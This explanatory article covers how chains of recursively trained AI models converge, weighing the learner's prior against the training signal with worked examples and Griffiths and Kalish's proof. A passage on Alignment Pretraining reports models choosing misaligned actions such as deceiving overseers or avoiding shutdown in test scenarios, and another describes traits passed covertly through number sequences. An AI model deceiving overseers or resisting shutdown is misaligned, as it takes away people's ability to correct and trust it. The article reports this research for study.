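# Convergence of recursively trained AI models: the role of the prior and of the training signal

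## Recursive training, priors and training signals

Recursive training means training an AI model on text, judgements of text, or research that earlier models produced. For example, a language model writes 10,000 answers to a set of questions, and a judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, checks them and keeps 3,000. Developers train a second model on those 3,000 answers, the second model writes 10,000 answers of its own, and the judge checks those too. One round of this loop is a *generation*, and a sequence of generations is a *chain*. After many generations the answers may look quite different from the first batch. Either the built-in tendencies of the model that learns (its *prior*) or the information that enters from outside (the *training signal*) could determine where the answers end up.

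In this loop, the *learner* is the model being trained. The *data passed on* are the 3,000 answers, a small sample of everything the previous model could have written. Researchers call this narrow channel the *bottleneck*, and the *judge* decides which answers pass through it. Many loops also add *fresh outside data* in every round, which is data that no model in the chain produced, such as new human writing or measurements.

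Real training loops work the same way at a larger scale. In *Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents for very long tasks, the large model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments. The researchers kept the 40,820 successful attempts, about a quarter of the total if each task got one attempt per environment, and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them. This is a single generation, and it becomes a chain once Qwen's output is used to train another model.

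### Where such loops run in 2026

Developers build some of these loops on purpose. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical tasks. Its developers first trained a version with rewards, had it write up to four reasoned answers per question, filtered these down to about a million, and trained a fresh model on the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models and then one final model to match their output probabilities. For tasks with no simple test of correctness, the same network both produces the answers and scores them.

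A loop can also form without anyone planning it, because developers take much of their training text from the web, and earlier models now write a good part of that text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with the share growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. This share of pages does not translate directly into a share of training data. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer who favours well-linked sources will collect less of this text. A slower loop forms through research when AI systems help to design their successors.

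### Three things called a prior

In the strict sense, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses that a learner holds before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The products, rescaled to sum to one, form the *posterior*, the learner's belief after seeing the data. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, applied Bayes' rule to people who learn a language from others who learned it the same way. Each hypothesis is a language, and the data are utterances.

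No neural network contains such a list of hypotheses, but Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that a language model given examples in its prompt behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner. In their account, the model's prior comes from its pretraining text and the instructions in the prompt, so two copies of one model with different instructions have different priors.

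People also use "prior" for the bias of an architecture and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. This bias is present whatever the network was trained on before. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, list several such biases in language models: training on next-word prediction favours frequent forms, networks tend towards simple patterns, and producing text one word at a time favours coherence between neighbouring words over coherence across a whole passage. A weak bias can grow large over a chain of generations. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) discusses chains of 300 generations, each with ten simple neural networks, that began with randomly generated quantifiers (words like "some" or "most"). "Some" is monotone, because if some dogs bark loudly, then some dogs bark. The networks found monotone quantifiers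 a little easier to learn, and the chains magnified this small advantage.

In practice most chains begin from a *starting model* that has already been pretrained, and this model is the third thing called a prior. The effect of training data depends heavily on the starting model's weights, not just its architecture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a small model a preference for some animal, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained other models on the numbers. Among students whose preference for the animal rose above that of every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student had started as the same model. The median was 6.0 points when the student had the same architecture and initial weights but had seen its pretraining data in a different order, and 0.8 points when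 the initial weights also differed.

The model that training starts from was itself learned from data, so whether something counts as prior or signal depends on the stage of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Pretraining* that a small amount of data can shape the prior. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI systems. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown, in 45% of test scenarios. A model trained with about 1% of added documents in which AIs behave well did so in 9%. The researchers call a pretrained model's tendency to choose aligned or misaligned actions its "alignment prior". Other language models had written the added documents, so the output of earlier models became a training signal during pretraining and then the prior for later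 training.

### Seed data, fresh data and selection

Whether the signal enters a chain once or repeatedly matters more than its size. *Seed data* go to the first generation only. For instance, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained a model on a small set of examples with a marked trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained each later model on text from its predecessor. Nothing renews the seed data, so whatever they contained has to survive every later bottleneck.

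Fresh real data renew the training signal: each generation trains on some new material from the world alongside the previous model's output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that this mixing can mitigate *model collapse*, the loss of accuracy or diversity from repeated training on unfiltered model output, and that the damage is worst where synthetic data progressively replace real data.

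In *selection*, a judge or a reward changes which parts of the model's output count, without adding new text. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that even a yes or no carries information from the judge into the next model. In their mathematical model, the judge only accepts or rejects data points, without revealing what it believes about the right answer, and these verdicts are enough to steer the chain.

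It is often hard to tell how much of the information in a selection step comes from outside the model. The filter in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* had three components. It compared each final answer with a reference answer, which is clearly outside information. It also had a language model criticise the reasoning, a signal that is only as independent as the critic. Finally, it favoured questions on which the model's own attempts agreed with one another. Such agreement may well go with correctness, but it adds no outside information, and selecting for it tends to strengthen whatever the model says most often. That component behaves more like prior than signal. The difficulty is greater in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the network being trained is also the judge. Its developers trained the judging ability on a small set of human annotations, so the outside information in its scores has to come from those annotations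 or from the task-specific scoring guides.

### Restarted and continued chains

After collecting data for the next generation, a developer must still choose which weights to train. In a *restarted chain*, every generation begins from the same starting model, and only data pass from one generation to the next. Guo and colleagues used a restarted chain in which each model wrote 50,000 passages and the researchers trained the original model on them, repeating this ten times. In a *continued chain*, each generation begins from the previous generation's weights. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a continued chain in which the most recently promoted model attempts the training tasks, a separate program grades the attempts, and training continues from that model's weights.

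*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gives a practical reason for restarting. The reward-trained model produced a narrow range of outputs, and further training from its weights would have preserved that narrowness. The team went back to the clean pretrained model and carried over only the filtered answers. They ran the cycle once, which they found sufficient, so their case provides little evidence about long chains.

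A restarted chain trains every generation from the same pretrained model, so the same prior applies each time. In a continued chain, only the first generation starts from the pretrained model. Each later one starts from the model the previous generation produced, so the prior changes along the chain. *The Frontier Must Grow* falls between the two, because its training penalises the model for moving away from the original base model, which preserves some of the original prior. Roe and colleagues ran both kinds of chain with one training method, in which a model learns to prefer some responses over others. Traits grew stronger from cycle to cycle in many of the continued chains but mostly did not in the restarted ones.

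### What it means for a chain to converge

In a hypothetical example with 100 chains of models, each model writes either American or British spelling, and the next model in the chain learns from a modest sample of its text. Of every 100 models trained on British text, 30 write American spelling, and of every 100 trained on American text, 10 write British. The table shows how many of the 100 current models write American spelling over time, from two opposite starting points, rounded to whole numbers.

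| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chains start British | 0 | 30 | 48 | 59 | 69 | 75 |
| All chains start American | 100 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 77 | 75 |

Both rows approach 75. At that point, on average, 7.5 chains leave American spelling in each generation and 7.5 return to it, so the split stays the same while individual chains keep switching. This 75 to 25 split is the *stationary distribution*, the distribution over outcomes that one more generation leaves unchanged. A *fixed point* is the same idea for a single quantity. The expected American share follows the rule "new share = 0.3 + 0.6 × old share", and 0.75 is the only value that the rule leaves unchanged.

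The 0.6 in that rule is the *convergence rate*, the number by which the remaining influence of the start is multiplied each generation. A gap of 75 chains becomes 45, then 27, then about 16. A rate near 1 means slow convergence. Griffiths and Kalish give the general formulas for two languages. If *a* is the chance of switching into the first language and *b* the chance of switching out of it, the first language ends with a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the convergence rate is the absolute value of 1 − *a* − *b*. With more than two outcomes, the switching chances form a table called the transition matrix, and the rate is the absolute value of its second eigenvalue.

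A chain is *ergodic* if it approaches the same stationary distribution wherever it starts. Some chains are not ergodic. If no model ever switched spelling, *a* and *b* would both be zero and each chain would always stay where it began. If every model switched, each chain would alternate between the two spellings without settling.

### The question, stated exactly

The spelling example does not explain where the 30 and the 10 came from. Suppose a judge starts discarding most British-spelled text, so that only 2 in 100 models trained on American text come out British, instead of 10. The American share then settles at about 94 instead of 75. But a learner with a stronger built-in leaning towards American spelling could produce the same switching rates without a judge, so an observer who sees only the final 94 cannot tell whether the judge or the learner's leaning caused it.

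Changing one factor at a time shows whether the prior and the signal each affect the long-run outcome. Let L(*p*, *s*, *x*) be the long-run distribution over outcomes for a chain with prior *p*, signal *s* and initial state *x*. The prior matters if L changes when *p* changes and *s* and *x* stay fixed. The same test applies to the signal, with *p* and *x* fixed. Seed data are part of *x*, so the long-run distribution of an ergodic chain does not depend on them, however informative they were. In a continued chain, the pretrained weights are also part of *x*.

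Tice and colleagues carried out half of this test over a single round. They gave their differently pretrained models identical further training for safety and helpfulness, and told each to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model pretrained with added documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. The prior therefore still mattered when the training signal was the same. Unexpectedly, a model pretrained on extra documents about *misbehaving* AIs also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The experiment doesn't show where many rounds of training would lead.

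L may depend on the prior alone, as Griffiths and Kalish proved for chains of Bayesian learners who each sample a hypothesis from their posterior. It may depend on the signal alone, as in the model of Yi and colleagues, where retraining under a judge's verdicts eventually brings the learner to the judge's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. It may also depend on both. In the analysis by Ren and colleagues, the judge rules out hypotheses that fail the task, and the prior determines the choice among those that remain. If a chain has several states that it can enter but never leave, its starting point also affects which one it ends up in. L may not exist if the chain cycles or wanders, or if the signal keeps changing as harder tasks and new data come in.

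## When each model samples from its posterior, the chain converges to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish analysed a chain of learners in which each learner receives data from the one before it and uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over hypotheses. The learner then samples one hypothesis from this posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner. As the chain goes on, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever data the first learner saw.

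A small example is enough to check this by hand. Suppose each model in a chain must work out from its data whether dates put the day or the month first. Before seeing any data, every model gives "day first" a probability of 0.8 and "month first" 0.2. Each model passes on a single date, such as 25/12 or 12/25, which matches its own hypothesis 90% of the time.

When a model receives a day-first date, the prior times the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for day first and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for month first, so the posterior probability of day first is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. For a month-first date, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the posterior probability of day first is 0.08/0.26, or 0.308. Because the model samples from its posterior, it will adopt day first almost a third of the time even when it receives a month-first date.

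### From one model to the next

The model's hypothesis affects its successor only through the date it writes. To find the chance that a learner adopts hypothesis *k* when its predecessor held hypothesis *h*, Griffiths and Kalish add up all the data *e* that the predecessor might have produced:

T(*k* | *h*) = Σₑ P(*k* | *e*) × P(*e* | *h*)

Here P(*e* | *h*) is the probability that a learner with hypothesis *h* produces the data *e*, P(*k* | *e*) is the posterior probability of *k* given those data, and Σₑ is the sum over all possible data. The example has two possible dates, so the sum has two terms. A model trained on data from a month-first model adopts day first with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. If the data come from a day-first model, the next model adopts day first with probability 0.906 and month first with probability 0.094.

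The formula for two outcomes gives a convergence rate of 1 − 0.374 − 0.094 = 0.532. The table shows the probability that a model holds the day-first hypothesis, for both possible starting points.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain starts month first | 0 | 0.374 | 0.573 | 0.679 | 0.766 | 0.799 |
| Chain starts day first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.857 | 0.830 | 0.809 | 0.800 |

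### The proof

The number 0.8 at the end of both rows is the prior probability of day first, and this is no accident of the figures chosen. Suppose that the hypotheses in one generation already follow the prior, so that a learner holds *h* with probability P(*h*). The probability that the next learner holds *k* is then:

1. Σₕ T(*k* | *h*) P(*h*), a sum over every hypothesis the predecessor might hold;
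2. = Σₕ Σₑ P(*k* | *e*) P(*e* | *h*) P(*h*), after writing out T;
3. = Σₑ P(*k* | *e*) [Σₕ P(*e* | *h*) P(*h*)], because P(*k* | *e*) is the same whatever the predecessor held;
4. = Σₑ P(*k* | *e*) P(*e*), because the bracket is the definition of P(*e*), the overall probability of the data under the prior;
5. = Σₑ [P(*e* | *k*) P(*k*) / P(*e*)] P(*e*), by Bayes' rule;
6. = P(*k*) Σₑ P(*e* | *k*) = P(*k*), because P(*e*) cancels and the probabilities of all possible data under *k* add up to one.

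So if one generation follows the prior, the next one does too. An example with 1,000 chains of date-writing models, 800 of them currently day first, shows the cancellation in the last step. On average, those 800 write 720 day-first dates and 80 month-first ones, and the other 200 write 20 and 180. In the next generation, 740 models receive a day-first date, and each adopts day first with probability 720/740, which gives 720 models. The 260 models that receive a month-first date adopt day first with probability 80/260, which gives another 80. The total is 800 again because, when models sample from the posterior, the share of those receiving each kind of date that adopt day first equals the share of those dates that day-first models wrote.

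The six steps prove that the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain. Convergence to the prior from any other start also requires the chain to be ergodic. Griffiths and Kalish give an informal reason to expect this convergence. The seed data enter the chain once, whereas the prior affects every learner's inference.

The same argument applies to the data. In the long run, the probability of seeing any particular data equals P(*e*), so 74% of the dates in the example will be day first. Griffiths and Kalish point out that this part of the result also covers learners who average the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, instead of committing to one. This is useful for language models because we don't have to assume that a network picks a single hypothesis when it trains.

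### The link to Gibbs sampling

Statisticians already used this alternation of learning and producing in *Gibbs sampling*, a method of drawing from a joint distribution over several variables when drawing from it directly is difficult. The program starts with arbitrary values, then repeatedly cycles through the variables, redrawing each from its distribution given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the values behave like draws from the joint distribution.

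In the date example, the joint distribution of hypothesis and date gives probability 0.72 to a day-first model with a day-first date, 0.08 to a day-first model with a month-first date, 0.02 to a month-first model with a day-first date, and 0.18 to a month-first model with a month-first date. Each learner redraws the hypothesis given the date, then the date given the hypothesis. The chain of models is therefore a Gibbs sampler for this joint distribution, in which day-first models have a total probability of 0.8.

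Because of this equivalence, results about Gibbs samplers also apply to chains of learners. For example, the distance to the final distribution falls geometrically by some standard measures. Exact rates are harder to find. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, derived sharp rates for several families of two-variable samplers and described useful running-time analysis for such chains as still a major research effort.

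### What the proof assumes

Every learner must have the same prior. A restarted chain of language models comes close to this. In a continued chain, the prior changes, so the chain may have no fixed distribution to converge to.

Learners must also correctly model how their predecessors produced the data, because step 5 uses the same P(*e* | *h*) for the learner's inference as step 2 does for the predecessor's output. Suppose the models in the example assume that dates match the writer's hypothesis 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%. They then give each date too much weight, and the long-run share of day-first models falls from 0.80 to 0.69. A judge who discards some dates before training causes a similar mismatch, unless the learner accounts for the filtering.

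Each learner has to sample from its posterior, because if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis, the chain generally converges to a distribution other than the prior. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption for people by citing *probability matching*, the well-documented tendency to choose each option about as often as it seems likely to be right. Whether the assumption holds for language models is an empirical question. Psychologists use these chains to measure people's priors, and researchers have since used them to measure language models' priors for quantities such as proportions and the strength of causes. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the proportion task and develops a method for telling whether a model chooses stochastically, as the theorem requires, or deterministically. If it chooses deterministically, the chain's end point can't be assumed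 to be the model's prior.

Finally, the chain must be ergodic, and no outside data may enter after the seed. Even one real date per generation would invalidate step 2, because the learner's data would no longer come entirely from its predecessor.

The theorem makes no assumption about the amount of data, so it holds without a bottleneck. It also requires only that learners act as if they were applying Bayes' rule. Guo and colleagues cite work from 2019 that found similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners trained by gradient-based optimisation, the general method used to train neural networks. That gives some reason to expect chains of networks to be pulled towards their built-in biases, but it is much weaker than a proof that the final distribution equals a particular prior.

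### A single chain keeps moving

The distribution of hypotheses across many chains converges to the prior, and so does the fraction of time that one very long chain spends on each hypothesis. An individual chain never settles on one hypothesis. In the example, it alternates forever between day-first runs, which last about 10.7 generations on average, and month-first runs, which last 2.7.

No individual learner's belief converges either. Guo and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that "the chain of posterior distributions" converges to the prior, but this is true only of the average posterior. In the example, a model that has received a date gives day first a probability of either 0.973 or 0.308, never the prior value of 0.8. In the long run, 74% of dates are day first, so the posteriors average 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8.

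*A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) demonstrates convergence to the prior in a larger simulation. Learners chose among 260 artificial languages for naming four meanings. Four of the languages were compositional, meaning that each part of a word stood for a part of the meaning, and the other 256 assigned words arbitrarily. The prior split half its probability among the four compositional languages, making each 64 times as probable as any arbitrary one. Over 10,000 generations the chain kept switching languages, and the share of time it spent on each matched that language's prior probability. When the researchers cut the compositional group's prior probability to 1%, those languages lost their advantage.

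Griffiths and Kalish observe that researchers stopped many earlier simulations once the language reached a steady state, which should not happen in a chain that can always move from any hypothesis to any other. Those chains may not have met the theorem's conditions. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) illustrates the theorem with a speaker of Quenya, a language invented by Tolkien, who teaches it to an English speaker, who teaches another, until Quenya vanishes and the learners teach each other English. This is a fair picture if the prior heavily favours English, but Quenya would still return occasionally, with a frequency depending on its prior probability.

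For the same reason, the end of one chain is poor evidence about a prior. Chazelle and Wang describe a 1932 experiment in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett started with a picture of an owl and had each person redraw the previous person's version from memory. After 20 rounds, the owl had become a cat. People may well have a bias towards drawing cats, but a single chain could also have produced one by chance.

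### More data per generation slows convergence

The six steps of the proof hold for any amount of data, so the limit stays at 0.8 however many dates each model passes on. More dates only slow the convergence, because each model is then more likely to recover its predecessor's hypothesis. The next table shows chains that start with the month-first hypothesis, with each date still matching the writer's hypothesis 90% of the time.

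| Dates passed on per generation | Convergence rate | Probability of day first after 3 generations | Generations until within 0.01 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.679 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.278 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.094 | 106 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.006 | about 1,840 |

With ten dates per generation, an observer of the first three generations would see almost nothing but month-first dates and could easily conclude that the seed had determined the outcome. Similarly, in the 260-language simulation, when each learner saw ten examples, individual compositional languages dominated for hundreds of generations at a time, yet the overall frequencies still matched the prior.

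The slowdown in the example is roughly exponential, because ten independent dates very rarely mislead a learner who has only two hypotheses to choose from. It is gentler when the hypotheses form a continuum, where neighbouring ones are hard to tell apart. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, derived the rate for learners who estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution from *m* observations. Each generation multiplies the expected distance from the prior mean by

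*c* = 1 / (1 + *r*/*m*)

where *r* is the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the prior. If the two variances are equal, *c* is 0.8 with 4 observations and about 0.976 with 40. The influence of the seed then halves in about 3 generations in the first case and about 28 in the second. One of the samplers that Diaconis and colleagues studied behaves much the same. In learning terms, each learner sees how many of *n* coin tosses came up heads, starts from the view that every bias of the coin is equally likely, draws a bias from its posterior, and tosses *n* times for the next learner. The expected gap from an even split shrinks by a factor of *n*/(*n* + 2), or 0.98 for 100 tosses.

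Griffiths and colleagues tested the prediction on 135 people. Each participant learned from examples how the length of a horizontal bar predicted a position on a vertical slider, then made predictions that became the next person's examples. The first person in every chain learned a falling line, in which longer bars went with lower positions. People find rising lines easier to learn, so the researchers expected the chains to flip to rising lines. When each person saw four examples, all five chains flipped, after 10, 5, 1, 6 and 3 generations. When each person saw 40 examples, either 40 different ones or four repeated ten times, only two of five chains flipped in either case, and the other three still produced a falling line after 11 generations.

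Each condition had only five chains, but in the analysis the probability that chains with four examples changed faster was above 99% in both comparisons. Speed also varies between experiments. Guo and colleagues cite one from 2007 in which people reached a rising line within one to four generations. The results fit the predicted effect on speed, but they can't confirm that the limit is the same, because most of the chains with 40 examples had not reached a limit when the experiment ended.

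### How long convergence takes with many hypotheses

A language model could adopt vastly more than two hypotheses. In *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2009) found that the time a chain takes to lose the influence of its start need not grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses. They described a language by *n* yes-or-no settings, such as whether speakers may leave out the subject of a sentence, which gives 2ⁿ possible languages. In each generation, the data reveal all but *m* randomly chosen settings. The learner copies the settings it can see and, because its prior is uniform, picks each of the others by a coin flip.

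Once learners have flipped a coin for every setting at least once, nothing remains of the first language. Working out how long this takes is a version of the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many boxes of cereal a person must buy to collect all *n* different coupons. The last few coupons take the longest to find because most boxes then contain one the person already has. If learners redraw one setting per generation, the expected number of generations is *n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. If they redraw *m* settings at a time, it grows in proportion to (*n*/*m*) log *n*.

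Ten settings give 1,024 languages and an expected wait of about 29 generations. Twenty settings give more than a million languages, but the expected wait rises only to about 72 generations. The number of settings is proportional to log N, where N is the number of hypotheses, so the number of generations grows like log N × log log N.

This speed depends on the structure of the model, in which the hypotheses divide into separate settings, the data contain no errors, and a fixed number of settings is left open each time. Rafferty and colleagues also simulated non-uniform priors and found that convergence was faster when the prior concentrated on fewer languages. They hesitated to draw strong conclusions about real languages, partly because their learners never talk to each other and each has only one teacher. The date example has only two hypotheses but still needs about 1,840 generations when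 each model passes on ten dates. Speed can depend far more on how often the data leave something to be settled by the prior than on the number of hypotheses.

### When the start never washes out

If the data determine the hypothesis regardless of the prior, the chain is not ergodic. Suppose that in the example a day-first model always writes a day-first date and a month-first model always writes a month-first one. A model that receives 12/25 then assigns day first a posterior probability of zero and adopts month first, as does every model after it. Each hypothesis is an *absorbing state*, which the chain can enter but never leave. The convergence rate is 1, and the seed alone determines the outcome.

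The proof still holds in this case. A population of chains that is 80% day first stays at 80%, so the prior is still a stationary distribution. But populations that start at 30% or zero also stay there. Every mixture is stationary, so a population keeps whichever one it starts with.

In their own two-language model, Griffiths and Kalish show that any noise or any overlap between the languages restores ergodicity. The date 3/3 looks the same under both conventions, so a model that receives it samples a convention from its prior. If models make no errors but one date in 20 is ambiguous in this way, the convergence rate is 0.95 and the chain still approaches the prior.

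An ergodic chain may still stay near its starting point for longer than anyone runs it. If dates match the writer's hypothesis 99.9% of the time and none are ambiguous, the convergence rate is 0.994, and a chain that starts with the month-first hypothesis needs about 700 generations to come within 0.01 of the limit. Chazelle and Wang prove that slowly increasing the amount of data per generation can preserve the first hypothesis indefinitely with high probability.

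Some features of the output can be absorbing while others are not. Suppose the models also choose between writing in English and in French, and each model can identify the language of its training text with certainty. A chain seeded with French text then stays in French. The models can infer the date format only imperfectly, and the distribution of date formats still converges to the prior's distribution over formats in French text.

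## How best-guess learners, mixed learners and growing data change the outcome

Convergence to the prior depends on several assumptions about the learners and their data, and relaxing any of them can change where the chain ends. Steadily increasing the amount of data can stop the chain from converging at all.

### Learners that take their best guess

A *best-guess learner* computes the same posterior as a sampling learner but always adopts the most probable hypothesis. In the date example, a sampling model that receives a single month-first date still adopts day first almost a third of the time, because day first has a prior probability of 0.8. A best-guess model always adopts the format of the date it receives.

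Each date has the wrong format 10% of the time under either hypothesis, so models switch from either hypothesis to the other at the same rate. In the long run, half the chains are day first and half are month first, regardless of the prior of 0.8.

Now suppose dates have the wrong format 25% of the time. After a month-first date, the prior times the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for day first and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for month first. Day first has the higher product even then, so every model in the chain adopts it, whichever format it sees. The two products are equal when 0.8 × *e* = 0.2 × (1 − *e*), which gives an error rate *e* of 0.2. A single month-first date overrides the prior only when the error rate is below this.

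The strength of the prior matters only at such thresholds. With 25% errors, priors of 0.76 and 0.99 for day first both lead every chain to day first. With 10% errors, any prior between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to an even split.

The amount of data also changes the limit for best-guess learners, but not for sampling learners. The table shows the long-run share of day-first models among best-guess learners. For sampling learners, every entry would be 0.80.

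| Dates passed on per generation | 10% errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The values jump up and down because the prior determines the model's choice only when the dates are split evenly or almost evenly between the formats, and how often that happens depends on the number of dates. With 10% errors and two dates, for instance, a model that sees one date in each format always picks day first.

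Griffiths and Kalish show that a chain of best-guess learners corresponds to a variant of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for fitting a statistical model when some data are missing. It fills in the missing data using the current hypothesis, picks the hypothesis that best explains the completed data, and repeats. In a chain of models, all the data are missing, and each model fills them in by writing dates.

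If each model could see everything its predecessor might write, in the right proportions, the data would fit the predecessor's hypothesis best. A different hypothesis could then win only if it had a higher prior probability. The chain would move to hypotheses with higher priors until no alternative had a prior high enough to outweigh its worse fit, perhaps stopping before it reached the most probable hypothesis. In an actual chain, each model sees only a small random sample, which can also lead it to a hypothesis with a lower prior than its predecessor's. The chain therefore usually converges to a distribution over hypotheses rather than a single one.

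### How weak biases become strong regularities

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed that passing a language from learner to learner can magnify weak biases. An earlier conference paper of the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006), gives numbers for a small case. Each artificial language in it has four meanings, and each meaning belongs to one of four classes, much as a verb belongs to a conjugation, so there are 256 possible languages. Four of these are fully regular, meaning that all their meanings share a class.

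The prior favours regularity only slightly. A fully regular language is 1.7 times as probable as one that puts every meaning in a different class, and the four regular languages together have 2.3% of the prior probability. Speakers express randomly chosen meanings and use the wrong class 5% of the time. The next table shows the combined long-run share of the four regular languages.

| Learners | Examples per generation | Long-run share of fully regular languages |
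|---|---|---|
| Sampling | any number | 2.3% |
| Best guess | 10 | 58% |
| Best guess | 6 | 70% |
| Best guess | 3 | 84% |

The increase comes from meanings the learner never sees. An irregular form survives only if it appears among the few examples passed on, whereas one example can be enough to pass on a regular rule. A best-guess learner fills every gap with the form its prior favours, even if the preference is slight, so fewer examples mean more gaps and more regularity. In the date example with one date and 10% errors, there were no gaps, and the bias disappeared instead of growing. Best-guess learning therefore magnifies a bias only when the data leave gaps.

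Dowman and colleagues tested this explanation by making some meanings more common than others. Irregular forms then survived mainly for the common meanings, because learners saw those forms often enough to copy them. In English, too, the ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

For best-guess learners, the order in which the prior ranks the languages often matters more than the size of the preference. Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, compared a weak and a strong bias in a version of the model with three meanings and three classes. The three fully regular languages had 12% of the prior probability under the weak bias and 30% under the strong one. Sampling learners ended at those same percentages, while best-guess learners ended at 75% under both biases. With no bias, the regular languages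 stayed at 11%, their share of the 27 possible languages, because there was no preference for the chain to magnify.

*Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, a later discussion of this work, argues that a feature found in nearly every human language need not reflect a strong constraint in the mind, because a weak bias could produce it. Similarly, a trait that appears in every model at the end of a chain need not reflect a strong bias in those models.

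Smith and Kirby offer an evolutionary argument that people might behave like best-guess learners. They assumed that natural selection favors learners who arrive at the same language as others who learned from the same source. Best-guess learners with some bias did better than samplers in every population of samplers they tried, by 12% to 39%, because two best-guess learners with similar data tend to reach the same conclusion. The argument depends on this assumption about selection, and developers do not select language models this way.

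### Between sampling and best guess

Sampling and best guess are the ends of a scale. Smith and Kirby describe learners who adopt a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* with a probability proportional to

[P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)]ʳ

With *r* = 1, the learner samples from its posterior. A larger *r* makes it more likely to choose its best guess, the most probable hypothesis, and as *r* approaches infinity it always does. The table applies this rule to the date example, with one date per generation.

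| *r* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of day first, 10% errors | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of day first, 25% errors | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Raising *r* weakens the prior's effect in the first row and strengthens it in the second. So to predict which way the limit moves, we need to know how reliable the data are as well as whether the learner is more decisive than a sampler.

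Language models have a similar-looking setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, like *r* = 2, and at a temperature near zero the software almost always picks the most probable word.

The comparison is loose because *r* affects which hypothesis a learner adopts, whereas temperature affects what a trained model writes. If a model gives "colour" a probability of 60% and "color" 40%, it writes "colour" 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. If the next model learns that share exactly and also writes at 0.5, it produces "colour" 84% of the time, and the one after that does so 96% of the time. If the first model had preferred "color" by the same margin, the chain would have moved towards "color" just as fast. In this example,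 low temperature increases the share of whichever spelling is already more common, even if the learners have no preference.

Temperature also works one word at a time. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and writes only "No" the other 40%. After "Yes", it continues in one of two equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. "No" is therefore the most probable complete answer, but at a temperature near zero the model begins with "Yes" every time. A low temperature can produce text that is not the model's best guess about the whole answer.

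### Learners with different priors

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, simulated chains of learners with different priors. The chains did not converge to the average of the priors, because the learners with the strongest biases had a disproportionate effect. Each learner saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and wrote ten sentences for the next learner. All the learners sampled from their posteriors.

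The simulation used two kinds of learner. Those with a weak bias expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, and those with a strong bias expected 9%. A chain of only one kind converged to that kind's expectation. In a chain with equal numbers of both, the average expectation was 38%, but only 27% of sentences followed the rule in the long run.

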